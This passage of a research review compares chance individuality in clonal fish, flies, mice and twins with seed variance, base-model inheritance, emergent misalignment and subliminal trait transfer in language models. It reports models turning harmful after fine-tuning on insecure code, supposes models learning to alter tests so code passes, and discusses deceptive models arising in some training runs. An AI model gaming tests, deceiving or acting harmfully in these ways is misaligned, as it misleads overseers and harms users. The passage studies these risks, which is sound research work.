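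*The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* (Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues, 2022) tracked 26 mollies from birth to find out when these differences begin. Each fish lived in its own tank and was photographed every three seconds, 11 hours a day, for ten weeks. On the first day, differences between individuals already accounted for 65% of the variance in hourly swimming speed. The differences then gradually widened, and a fish's speed in the first week predicted its speed in the tenth. The 65% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 30%, because readings from a single day also reflect temporary differences in how the fish behaved that day. Because each fish stayed in its own tank, any lasting effect of the tank would also look like a trait of the fish. The 2017 experiment had avoided this problem by testing all the fish in one arena.

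A larger experiment suggests that some of this variation depends on the mother. Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026), in *Born This Way*, tracked 107 mollies from one clonal line for four weeks. The identity of a fish's mother accounted for 66% of the variance in speed, and differences between individuals accounted for 6%. For time spent near a shelter, the figures were 2% and 27%. Laskowski and colleagues had found no effect of the mother on speed, perhaps because they had too few fish and mothers to detect one. The mothers' own behavior did not predict that of their young, so Gallagher and colleagues suspect influences such as hormones or the supplies in the egg.

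In a twin study, an influence that siblings share would count toward C, the shared-environment component. In an experiment with too few families, researchers can mistake it for chance. Researchers who retrain networks run a similar risk, but Tang and colleagues could discover the mislabeled PolyPythias by inspecting the saved weights, while the fish researchers had no preserved eggs to inspect.

Gallagher and colleagues also raised some of the fish in water that carried the scent of a predator. These fish swam more slowly and stayed closer to shelter on average, but they differed from one another as much as the other fish did. A shared condition can change a population without making its members more alike. Training data may likewise shift the average behavior of the models trained on it while leaving the differences between seeds as large as before.

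### Chance wiring in the brains of flies

Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues (2020), in *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system*, traced a difference in fruit flies' behavior to a particular accident of growth, which none of the experiments above did. A fly placed between two black stripes that it cannot reach walks back and forth between them. Some flies keep to a narrow path and others wander, and each fly walks in much the same way days later.

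The researchers linked these habits to a group of visual nerve cells that cross from one side of the brain to the other. Leao and colleagues report that flies have between 22 and 68 of these cells, and that chance determines which of two regions each cell grows into. The resulting wiring is nearly symmetrical in some flies and lopsided in others. Flies with more lopsided wiring walked narrower paths. The strength of this correlation was 0.67 across 103 flies, so the wiring accounted for about 45% of the variance in path width.

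When Linneweber and colleagues then silenced the cells, the correlation disappeared, and when they made the wiring more lopsided, the flies oriented better. Breeding from the most extreme flies did not produce extreme offspring, which rules out genes as the main cause. The experiment therefore gives much better evidence for developmental noise than an unexplained remainder does, though only for one behavior in one insect species.

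A fly's wiring corresponds better to a network's finished weights than to its initialization. The fly uses its wiring more or less as it grew, and the finished weights directly determine what the network does. Initialization resembles the wiring in that chance determines both before any learning, but training changes the starting weights. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, sharing those starting weights did not make models' refusals measurably more alike.

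### Is a new seed like the nonshared environment?

Clones and retrained networks both come to differ without different genes or deliberately different treatment. One large event rarely explains the difference. Plomin describes a study in which researchers interviewed identical twins where only one of each pair had suffered from major depression. Just one pair blamed a single event, a motorcycle accident. In a network, altering one weight at the start of training can change the outcome, but many other alterations would have changed it too. Knowing which weight was altered therefore does little to explain why one network refuses more requests than the other.

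Events differ more between twins than between networks. One twin may have an accident that the other doesn't, whereas two networks with different seeds are usually trained on the same documents in a different order. How much this matters depends on what E consists of in people. If E is mostly biological noise, as Plomin suspects, changing the seed may reproduce it fairly well, but if E comes from thousands of small experiences that only one twin has, changing the seed leaves out much of it. Experimenters could approximate E more closely by drawing a new sample of documents from the same sources for each network.

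Animals also partly choose what happens to them. *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?*, a review of research on new nerve cells, describes the nonshared environment as the part that depends on an individual's own actions. A mouse that explores finds new places, which may encourage it to explore further. If choice matters, animals with more to choose from should differ more. In *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018) kept 40 genetically identical mice in a rich enclosure and 40 in standard cages. They found that the enclosure increased the variation in some traits.

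A network's predictions during pretraining don't affect which text it sees next. In reinforcement learning, the model's behavior does affect what it learns, because rewards can strengthen only behavior it has tried. Suppose that on each attempt a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying a certain shortcut, such as altering a test that its program should pass. If training consists of 10,000 attempts and that chance stays the same until the first try, about 37% of runs will never try the shortcut. In the other runs, a reward may turn it into a habit. Experiments that vary only the pretraining seed and then train the models on examples could therefore underestimate how much chance matters in models trained heavily with rewards.

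Measurement error is a smaller problem for models than for animals. *Lifetime development of behavioural phenotype in the house mouse (Mus musculus)* describes an experiment in which 40 inbred mice spent five minutes in an open box at 85 days of age and again at 120 days. The distances they covered in the two tests correlated at only about 0.36. Some of the mice may really have changed between tests, but if the whole discrepancy came from error, researchers would need to average about 16 tests per mouse to reach a reliability of 0.90. By then the mice would be older and used to the box. With models, repeating questions removes nearly all of this noise, so researchers should subtract measurement error from E in people before comparing it with the variation between seeds.

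Chance effects also last longer in a model than in a person, because a finished model's weights stay the same until someone trains it again. Plomin cites studies of adults in which nonshared influences on personality correlated at about 0.50 across five years, so much of what makes twins differ at 30 has changed by 35.

Plomin also asks whether a life would turn out the same if the same events were replayed. Identical twins in one family are the closest he can get to this experiment, and they suggest that a life would turn out differently. Engineers can run the experiment exactly on a network, and they can also return to any step, change one thing and see what follows. The result is still random in Plomin's sense that nobody can predict it, since engineers can learn how using seed 43 instead of 42 changes the model only by training it.

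On these points, changing the seed is more like developmental noise than the nonshared environment as a whole. It leaves out most differences in experience, and before reinforcement learning it also leaves out the effects of choice.

### One draw shared by every copy

Chance in training has different consequences from chance in human development because people can use many copies of one model. Suppose that 1 in 20 accountants, through accidents of development, tends to hide mistakes. A firm that hires 1,000 accountants at random will usually get between 36 and 64 who do this. If 1 in 20 training runs produces a model with the same tendency, and the firm uses 1,000 copies of one model, either all of the copies will have the tendency or none will. The expected number is 50 in both cases, but the firm with human accountants can plan for roughly 50. Its honest accountants may also catch the others,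 whereas copies that share the tendency are less likely to catch one another.

The average behavior of a large group shows the same contrast. Let B be the variance that comes from chance in development or training, and W the variance from passing circumstances, such as the wording of a request or the random choice of tokens. If these are independent, the variance of the average over n people or n copies is:

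People: (B + W) / n

Copies of one model: B + W / n

Averaging over a million people nearly eliminates both kinds of chance, but averaging over a million copies nearly eliminates only W. B remains in full because all the copies share the same draw of it.

Davey Smith explains why averaging matters in public health with the example of Winnie, who lit a cigarette from the candles on her hundredth birthday cake after 93 years of smoking. Nobody could have predicted that she would escape lung cancer, but health officials can be confident that less smoking will mean fewer cancers, because luck like hers averages out over a population. A developer who trains one large model has no population of training runs to average over, so a training method that improves the typical outcome may still give this developer a worse model than the old method would have.

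Developers test a model before release, correct some of its faults and may discard it, which reduces the risk from flaws that their tests can detect. They can also learn about every copy by testing one, because all the copies come from the same training run and share its dispositions until someone trains or instructs them differently. An employer, by contrast, can't learn about 1,000 accountants by interviewing one. When a developer trains a new version, chance may produce different dispositions, but if the version uses the same base model, the chance effects of pretraining carry over.

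Testing one model thoroughly shows a lot about that model but much less about the method that produced it. However many questions the developer asks, one model is a single observation of the method. Chang and colleagues' models often differed noticeably from the average of models trained the same way, and asking more questions would not have reduced that difference.

Rare but serious outcomes are even harder to rule out. If a method produces a deceptive model in a fifth of runs, a developer who trains one model has an 80% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The developer would need 14 independent runs to have a 95% chance of getting at least one deceptive model, and would also need a test that can detect the deception.

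Few developers could afford 14 runs of a leading model. Repeating only the post-training costs less but would miss the chance effects of pretraining. Judging by Chang and colleagues' figures for overall failure rates, it would reveal little more than a third of the variance due to chance. Small models are cheap enough to train many times from scratch, but nobody knows whether the differences between seeds are equally large in leading models. Until someone finds out, a company that follows another developer's published method should test its own model as carefully as if the method were new.

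## The same fine-tuning given to different base models

Researchers can study what a base model contributes by giving several base models the same fine-tuning. If the base model counts as a model's inheritance, this resembles an adoption study. They can also fine-tune copies of one base model on different data, which is like raising identical twins in different families.

### Swapping the data between two base models

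In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and the older T5-11B, on each of two datasets of instructions with good answers. They call this design cross-tuning. One dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between a user and an assistant, while the other, Flan, gathers more than 1,000 language tasks in a single-question format. Developers had originally fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan. The researchers trained each combination with three seeds, which produced 12 models.

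They then scored every model on 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment. The models answered matched pairs of questions, one neutral and one with an added element that tends to mislead people. In the test for anchoring, the neutral question asked a manager how much testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure. The other version first asked whether the manager intended to allocate more than 74%. For 30 of the biases, the score for each pair is:

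score = k × (neutral answer − loaded answer) / larger of the two answers

Here k is 1 or −1, depending on which direction counts as biased. A model that allocates 50% after the neutral question and 80% after the loaded one scores (80 − 50) / 80, or about 0.38. A score near 0 means the added element made no consistent difference, and a negative score means it shifted the model's answers in the opposite direction from people's.

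Each model's 32 average scores are its coordinates in a 32-dimensional space. If the base model matters most, models with the same base model should lie close together. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score. For each model, a is its average distance from the others in its own group, and b is its average distance from those in the other group. The silhouette score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, averaged over all models. It is near 1 for tight groups that lie far apart and near 0 for groups that overlap completely.

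Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014. An algorithm that split the models into two natural groups, without any information about their training, also got 0.104. So the base model mattered more than the fine-tuning data, but the groups overlapped heavily. Models with the same base model were only 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base model.

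The researchers also published the scores for each seed, so the variance can be divided by source. The shares below come from summing the variance over all 32 biases and correcting for the noise left after averaging three seeds.

| Source of difference | Share of variance in bias scores |
|---|---|
| Base model | 12% |
| Fine-tuning data | 6% |
| Particular combination of the two | 4% |
| Fine-tuning seed and measurement error | 78% |

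The base model explains about twice as much of the variation as the data does, but the seed explains more than both. Measurement error can explain only a little of the 78%, because most scores rest on 1,000 test cases. Itzhak and colleagues describe the effect of randomness as mild, which is fair given the size of the shifts. But most of the bias scores are close to zero, so even mild shifts are large compared with the differences between base models. This may be why the fine-tuning seed matters so much more here than it did for refusal patterns in the study of 150 models.

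The balance also varies from one bias to another, as these averages over three seeds illustrate:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing (reacting to wording, such as "90% survival" instead of "10% mortality") | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
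| Loss aversion (weighing losses more than equal gains) | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Information bias (seeking information that cannot affect the decision) | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

Belief bias and framing vary with the base model, while loss aversion varies with the fine-tuning data. Information bias is high in only one combination of model and data, but this could be chance, since the three T5 models trained on Tulu-2 ranged from −0.38 to 0.38. Among 32 biases, a few will also show neat patterns by chance.

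Belief bias also shows that a base model can contribute to a bias that appears only after later training. Before fine-tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 on this measure and T5 scored −0.03, so neither showed the bias. After fine-tuning on either dataset, they differed by about 0.3. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports something similar for models that change their answers in response to irrelevant cues, such as an answer the user suggests. Four of five base models did this no more than 4% as often as the assistants built from them. But the base models already had a faint internal trace of the bias, and post-training strengthened it three- to fivefold, so it would be misleading to attribute such a bias to either stage alone.

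### How far the result reaches

OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, pretraining corpus and pretraining run, so cross-tuning can't show which of these makes OLMo more prone to framing. The 150-model study, by contrast, could separate the run from the corpus. Itzhak and colleagues say the biases come from pretraining, but the experiment supports only the broader claim that they come from something in the base model.

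The fine-tuning was also light, which probably leaves more of the base model's character in place. The researchers used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. To check whether this explained the result, they tested six models that other groups had built from Llama 2 and Mistral by training all the weights. Grouping the models by base model again gave clearer clusters than grouping them by dataset, with silhouette scores of 0.096 and 0.014, so light training can't be the whole explanation. But range restriction is a problem here too, because neither comparison included data meant to change these biases. The datasets teach a model to follow instructions, and a dataset full of framing problems with correct answers might well have accounted for a larger share of the variation.

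Developers often build on a model that someone else has already fine-tuned, or merge several models by combining their weights. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) traced these lineages among 2,934 public models and used them to predict test scores. The simplest method predicted a model's result on each question by averaging the results of its closest relatives. For 200 models held back for testing, its predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.523, compared with 0.256 for a method that used each model's size, architecture and type, along with other models' results.

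These tests measure skills, and lineage predicted some skills much better than others. Among descendants of the base model Qwen 2.5-7B, the average score of a model's relatives predicted its complex reasoning fairly well (0.612) but its instruction following poorly (0.175). Following instructions is closer to a disposition, and much fine-tuning tries to change it. Both figures are rough because the test included only 18 models, but they fit the idea that models inherit less of whatever their later training targets.

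### Emergent misalignment

Harmful fine-tuning gives a stronger test than the ordinary fine-tuning in these studies, because its effects can be large in one model and absent in another. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers to programming requests that contained security flaws and didn't warn the user about them. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general.

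Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models from four families. They fine-tuned each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, separately, on secure code, to control for any damage that fine-tuning does regardless of content. The models then completed 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code. Another AI model rated the completions from 0 to 10, and the difference in ratings between the secure and insecure versions measures emergent misalignment.

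GPT-4o became misaligned again, but the open models varied widely. These are six of them:

| Model before fine-tuning | Weights (billions) | Gap, one seed | Gap, other seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

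Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B had a statistically significant gap under both seeds. Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base had one under a single seed. Six models, including the small Llama in the last row, did not become misaligned under either seed, and one had results for only one seed.

The three mixed cases are weaker evidence for chance than they seem. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the reported significance levels imply standard errors of about 1.1 and 0.9 points, so the difference between 1.34 and 2.29 could easily be noise. One result can be statistically significant and another not, even when the two aren't reliably different. The difference between models is much more certain, because no plausible error would make the small Llama look like DeepSeek-V3.1.

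Schreiber and Goldstein found larger gaps in larger models. The correlation was 0.67, but it depends mainly on the few models above 200 billion weights. The choice of data also changed which models were susceptible. All 12 models became misaligned when trained on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, partly because the test questions were about harm and safety, which is close to the subject of the medical advice.

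Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) varied the data more systematically in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and tracked eight kinds of bad behavior, leaving out test questions on the subject of the training. They measured how much fine-tuning increased bad behavior as a share of the largest possible increase. A model that misbehaves 20% of the time before training and 60% afterwards has risen 40 of a possible 80 percentage points, so it scores 0.5. Average scores across all datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Size made no clear difference among these models, the largest of which had 70 billion weights.

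Models with similar averages could also go wrong in different ways. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B scored 0.217 and 0.236 overall. The same 13 datasets made the Qwen model noticeably more sycophantic, or ready to agree with users' mistakes (0.223), but barely changed the Gemma model on this measure (0.005). The Gemma model scored higher on deception, at 0.583 compared with 0.408 for the Qwen model.

Some of the variation may come from the training method. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and in 48 of its 64 layers LoRA did not reach the parts that combine information across the text. The model may have resisted the bad data because LoRA could change less of it. The amount of training matters too. In DeepSeek-V3.1, Schreiber and Goldstein found no significant misalignment after 8 of 40 steps, though the model had already learned at least 93% of the insecure coding skill. Models that seem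 resistant might therefore have needed more steps. Using the same learning rate for every model, which controls the size of each step, does not remove this problem, because the same rate can be strong for one model and weak for another.

### What the data meet in the model

Differences in susceptibility would be easier to interpret if researchers could predict them from the model before the harmful training. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to predict which prompts would get harmful answers. They ran the original model on the training prompts and averaged its internal activity. They then measured how far its activity on each of 822 test prompts was from that average. After the harmful training, prompts that had been closer to the average generally got more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12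 pairings of model and dataset. The correlation would be weaker for single prompts, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer of each network that gave the best result.

This distance depends on both the model and the data. Two models can represent the same medical question differently, so the same dataset may lie close to a question about money in one model and far from it in the other. The form of the data also affects the result. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Changes of this kind cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average, and advice was generally more effective than code.

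In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a model's seeming resistance to being misaligned a second time depended on the length of the answers in its training data. They trained the model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. About 40 good examples were enough to restore the model's behavior, and the second round of bad advice then had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round misaligned the model again.

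In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared how harmful the misaligned model's answers were, question by question, with those of the base model before any post-training. The correlation was about 0.30 on two large sets of questions. This is modest, and some of it may not be inherited, because almost any model tends to answer certain questions harmfully. A comparison with an unrelated base model would show how much of the correlation is due to the questions. Zhang and colleagues also point out that if the original model determined the outcome, different harmful datasets would produce nearly the same score on any given question, and they did not.

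### When neither side has a fixed share

In a gene–environment interaction, the effect of an environment depends on a person's genes. Phenylketonuria is the standard example. Children with this inherited condition cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a component of most proteins. An ordinary diet damages their brains but not those of other children, and a diet low in phenylalanine, started early, prevents most of the damage. The damage requires both the genes and the ordinary diet, so it can't be divided into a share caused by each.

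Emergent misalignment has the same structure when one model is susceptible to a dataset and another isn't. Suppose two models give harmful answers at these rates after fine-tuning:

| | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant model | 2% | 2% |
| Susceptible model | 2% | 42% |

The average over the four cells is 12%. The susceptible model averages 22% and the resistant one 2%, so the choice of model moves the rate 10 points above or below 12%. The choice of data has the same effect. Adding these two effects predicts 32% for the susceptible model trained on insecure code, which is 10 points too low, and the other three predictions are also wrong by 10 points. Squaring these 10-point differences gives a variance of 100 each for the model, the data and their interaction, so each accounts for a third of the total.

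A researcher who ignored the interaction could reach opposite conclusions from this table. Without noise, copies of one model trained on the same data behave alike, so their correlation is 1. Different models trained on the same dataset, the counterpart of adoptive siblings, have a correlation of 1/3. A researcher who used this to estimate the effect of the data would attribute the remaining 2/3 to inheritance. Copies of one model trained on different datasets, the counterpart of identical twins raised apart, also have a correlation of 1/3. A researcher who used this to estimate the effect of inheritance would attribute the remaining 2/3 to the data. In both cases, the researcher counts the interaction as part of the cause they did not measure directly.

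The shares of variance also depend on how common each kind of model and dataset is. Suppose 90% of models are susceptible and developers train half of all models on insecure code. The data then account for 82% of the variance, the model for 9% and the interaction for 9%. If half the models are susceptible and 90% are trained on insecure code, the model accounts for 82%, the data for 9% and the interaction for 9%. The average effect of insecure code also differs, at 36 points in the first population and 20 in the second, even though each model responds to each dataset in the same way. Without an interaction, insecure code would raise the rate by the same number of points in every model, so its average effect would be the same in both populations.

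Whether two models respond differently can also depend on the scale. If one model rises from 20% to 35% and another from 70% to 85%, both have worsened by 15 points. But on the measure that Domingues and colleagues use, the first scores 0.19 and the second 0.5, because the second had less room left to rise. Researchers can remove some interactions by choosing another scale, but not when one model worsens and another doesn't change at all, which is roughly the contrast between DeepSeek-V3.1 and the small Llama.

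Estimating an interaction reliably also takes several runs of each combination. Domingues and colleagues trained each of their 104 combinations once, so if one model reacted unusually strongly to one dataset, that could be a real interaction or chance variation in that run. Itzhak and colleagues used three seeds, which allows them to separate the two roughly, but the 4% share for particular combinations is small enough to be noise.

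## Traits passed between related and unrelated models

Developers often fine-tune a model on text that another model wrote, and this text can change the student in ways nobody could predict from reading it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model with a preference for owls could pass that preference to another model through lists of numbers. They called this transfer of a trait through seemingly unrelated data subliminal learning. In their experiments it worked when the two models shared a base model and failed when they didn't, so a shared base model seemed to work like kinship.

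### How a preference passes through numbers

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The teacher is a model with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every question) telling it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. Experimenters ask the teacher to continue a series such as 378, 232, 489, 550 with more random numbers, and discard every answer that contains anything else. The student is a copy of the same model without the instructions about cats. The experimenters fine-tune the student on the remaining answers, then ask for its favorite animal in 50 different wordings. The student names cats much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

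Skills can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count how often a letter occurs in a string of words. They then trained a student on the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions, after removing anything about counting letters or spelling. The student's accuracy at counting rose from 27% to 44%, and to 60% in the best configuration. A student trained on answers to the same instructions from a model that hadn't been trained to count stayed at 27%.

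Whether a trait passes seems to depend on which model the student is, which suggests that the answers don't contain a message any model could decode. Dubiński and colleagues recount that in the original experiments a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Their own counting teacher, a Qwen model, had no effect on a student from another family, Nemotron. That student got 9.5% of the counts right, compared with 9.3% for its control, although it reached 81% when they directly taught it to count.

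### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues also offered a theory, which Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, explain and test. It considers one small training step by a student that starts from the same weights as the teacher. Let d be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. A step of size η toward the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by

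η JᵀJd

The dot product of this step with d measures how far the student moves in the teacher's direction. It equals η|Jd|², which can't be negative because it is a square. If d was a small step that reduced the teacher's error on the trait, the student's step will also reduce that error or leave it unchanged, whatever the training data are about.

An invented network with two weights, u and v, shows how this works. Both weights start at 0. The network's preference for owls is u, and its output on number prompts is u + v. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises u to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. A student with the same starting weights then learns to output 1 on number prompts. This training raises both of its weights equally, to 0.5, so the student acquires half the teacher's preference for owls without any training on owls.

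In an unrelated network, u might have the opposite effect on numbers, so that the output is v − u. Learning to output 1 would then lower u to −0.5, and the student would end up with an aversion to owls. The effect of each weight in a real network depends on the others, so the same training can affect networks with different starting weights differently.

Kitkana and Arora checked whether the theory holds over many steps, using a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned the digits through the ten outputs. A student with the same initial weights then learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student recognized an average of 55% of digits, compared with 10% expected from guessing.

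The steps that brought the student closer to the teacher's spare outputs were almost unrelated to those that would have improved its digit recognition, but 78% of them improved it slightly. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that improved digit recognition, the student matched the spare outputs just as well, but its accuracy fell to 10%.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that transfer in the same kind of network failed without shared initialization, which they call "a strict prerequisite". The theory implies only that a small step from a shared starting point won't move the student away from the trait, not that the effect will be noticeable or that unrelated models can't pass on traits.

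### Degrees of relatedness

In the original experiments, models with the same starting point were built from the same finished model, so they shared everything from its first random weights to its last training step. Tang and colleagues, who discovered the mislabeled PolyPythias, varied parts of this shared history separately. They used 160-million-weight Pythia models, which all have the same architecture and training corpus, and the 1-billion-weight OLMo models from DataDecide.

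Tang and colleagues fine-tuned teacher models to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal, then trained student models on 10,000 of each teacher's number lists. Each student had a control trained on an unmodified model's lists. The gain is the probability the student gives to the animal minus the probability its control gives, in percentage points. Because many combinations of training settings had little effect, they counted the runs in which a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did.

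| What teacher and student share | Pythia: runs that beat every control | Pythia: median gain in those runs | OLMo: runs that beat every control | OLMo: median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Initialization only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data only (order in Pythia, corpus in OLMo) | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

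The medians leave out the unsuccessful runs, so they exaggerate the typical effect, especially for unrelated models. But chance can't explain the successes. Among Pythia models that shared neither initialization nor data order, 5,010 runs beat every control, and chance alone would produce more than 586 such runs only 5% of the time. The largest gain among these runs was 61 points.

The Pythia medians fall as the models become less related, much as resemblance does in a family. Shared data order may contribute nothing, because students that shared only data order beat every control slightly less often than students that shared neither data order nor initialization. In the OLMo models, sharing only the initialization was no better than sharing nothing. Training may have erased more of the initial weights' influence in the OLMo pairs because they trained on different text, while the Pythia pairs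 trained on the same text in a different order.

The Pythia result also contrasts with Chang and colleagues' finding that sharing an initialization didn't make models' refusals measurably more alike. Initial weights might affect how a network represents numbers and animals but not which requests it refuses.

Traits can therefore pass between language models without shared initialization, although the small digit network seems to require it. Preferences passed between Pythia models of different sizes, which can't have the same initial weights, and between Pythia and OLMo. The earlier failures are consistent with this, because an experiment with only a few runs would usually miss such small effects.

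Identical starting weights don't guarantee transfer either. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with copies of Pythia saved during pretraining. Teachers trained from early copies learned their preferences almost perfectly but passed on little to students that started from the same copy. Transfer rose sharply only with copies from later in pretraining.

Two language models may share some associations even if they started from different weights, because both learned from human writing, whereas the spare outputs of two digit networks have nothing in common. Traits should pass through these shared associations more easily in ordinary prose than in numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that a favorable attitude to New York City or Ronald Reagan passed between model families through normal-looking text, though only under some conditions.

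Another method takes existing pairs of better and worse answers and keeps those whose ranking the teacher favors more strongly because of its trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effects of these pairs also carry over to different student models.

Tang and colleagues also tried a more direct form of teaching, in which the student writes text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token. Students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. But the teacher's probabilities include one for the word "bear", so they can reveal the preference even if the word never appears in the text.

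In a version of the experiment that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, the researchers left out the names of animals. Transfer within one model fell sharply but didn't disappear, while almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one. Much of the transfer between different models may therefore have come from the student learning about bears directly from animal names.

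### What carries the preference

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that changes a model's behavior when added to its internal activity. The researchers measured the average shift that a system prompt about cats causes in the teacher's internal activity. Adding this shift to a model without the prompt made its number lists pass on the preference for cats, and removing it from a teacher with the prompt almost stopped the transfer. Training produced a similar shift in the student, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the preference.

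A vector that makes a model prefer cats also changes which numbers it chooses, in a way that may be specific to that model. This could explain why relatedness matters when traits pass between models. When Blank and colleagues gave an OLMo model its own vector for a trait, it became worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that students copied the vector when the teacher's preference came from adding that vector, but not when it came from a system prompt. Both kinds of students acquired the preference. Part of the disagreement with Blank and colleagues may come from measurement. Hadley and Gultepe looked for a vector derived from questions about animals, while Blank and colleagues looked for the shift that the prompt itself caused. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train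 a steering vector on numbers from a prompted teacher.

A single vector also seems too simple to explain the transfer of skills. The best one Dubiński and colleagues found for counting letters gave 49% accuracy, compared with 60% for their best student. On counts higher than any in the teacher's training, accuracy was 11% for the student and zero with the vector. Blank and colleagues themselves say that steering vectors don't explain the whole effect.

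Hadley and Gultepe think the preference passes through accidental connections in the weights. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the altered model as both teacher and student. If the numbers reflected meaningful associations, such as cats and nine lives, the noise should have weakened the transfer. Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. They conclude that teacher and student need the same initialization, but the results from unrelated models contradict this. Accidental connections would still explain why the transfer is so much stronger between copies of one model.

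Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. LoRA's rank controls how complex a change those weights can make. In a Qwen model, a preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, but neither passed with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning.

However, experimenters have since produced transfer at every LoRA rank they tried, and with full fine-tuning, by adjusting the learning rate and using up to a million number lists. Tang and colleagues also produced it with full fine-tuning in Pythia. LoRA makes transfer easier but isn't necessary for it.

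Nief and colleagues also found that the preference can depend on a few words of context. They trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, with Qwen's default system prompt in place. The student then mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with that prompt but in only 13% with an empty one, compared with 9% before training. Because the preference nearly disappeared when the prompt changed, it hardly counts as a disposition.

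Tang and colleagues tested whether number frequencies alone can pass on a preference. They recorded how often each number came first in a teacher's lists, then replaced all the numbers in another set of lists with random draws at those frequencies. This removed any pattern in the order of the numbers. The new lists produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments with larger chat models, shuffling the numbers among a teacher's answers had removed most of the effect.

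The signal therefore seems to take different forms in different models. The frequency and steering-vector explanations are also compatible, because a steering vector could change how often the teacher writes each number, and the student could learn a similar vector to match those frequencies.

### Teaching down a line of copies

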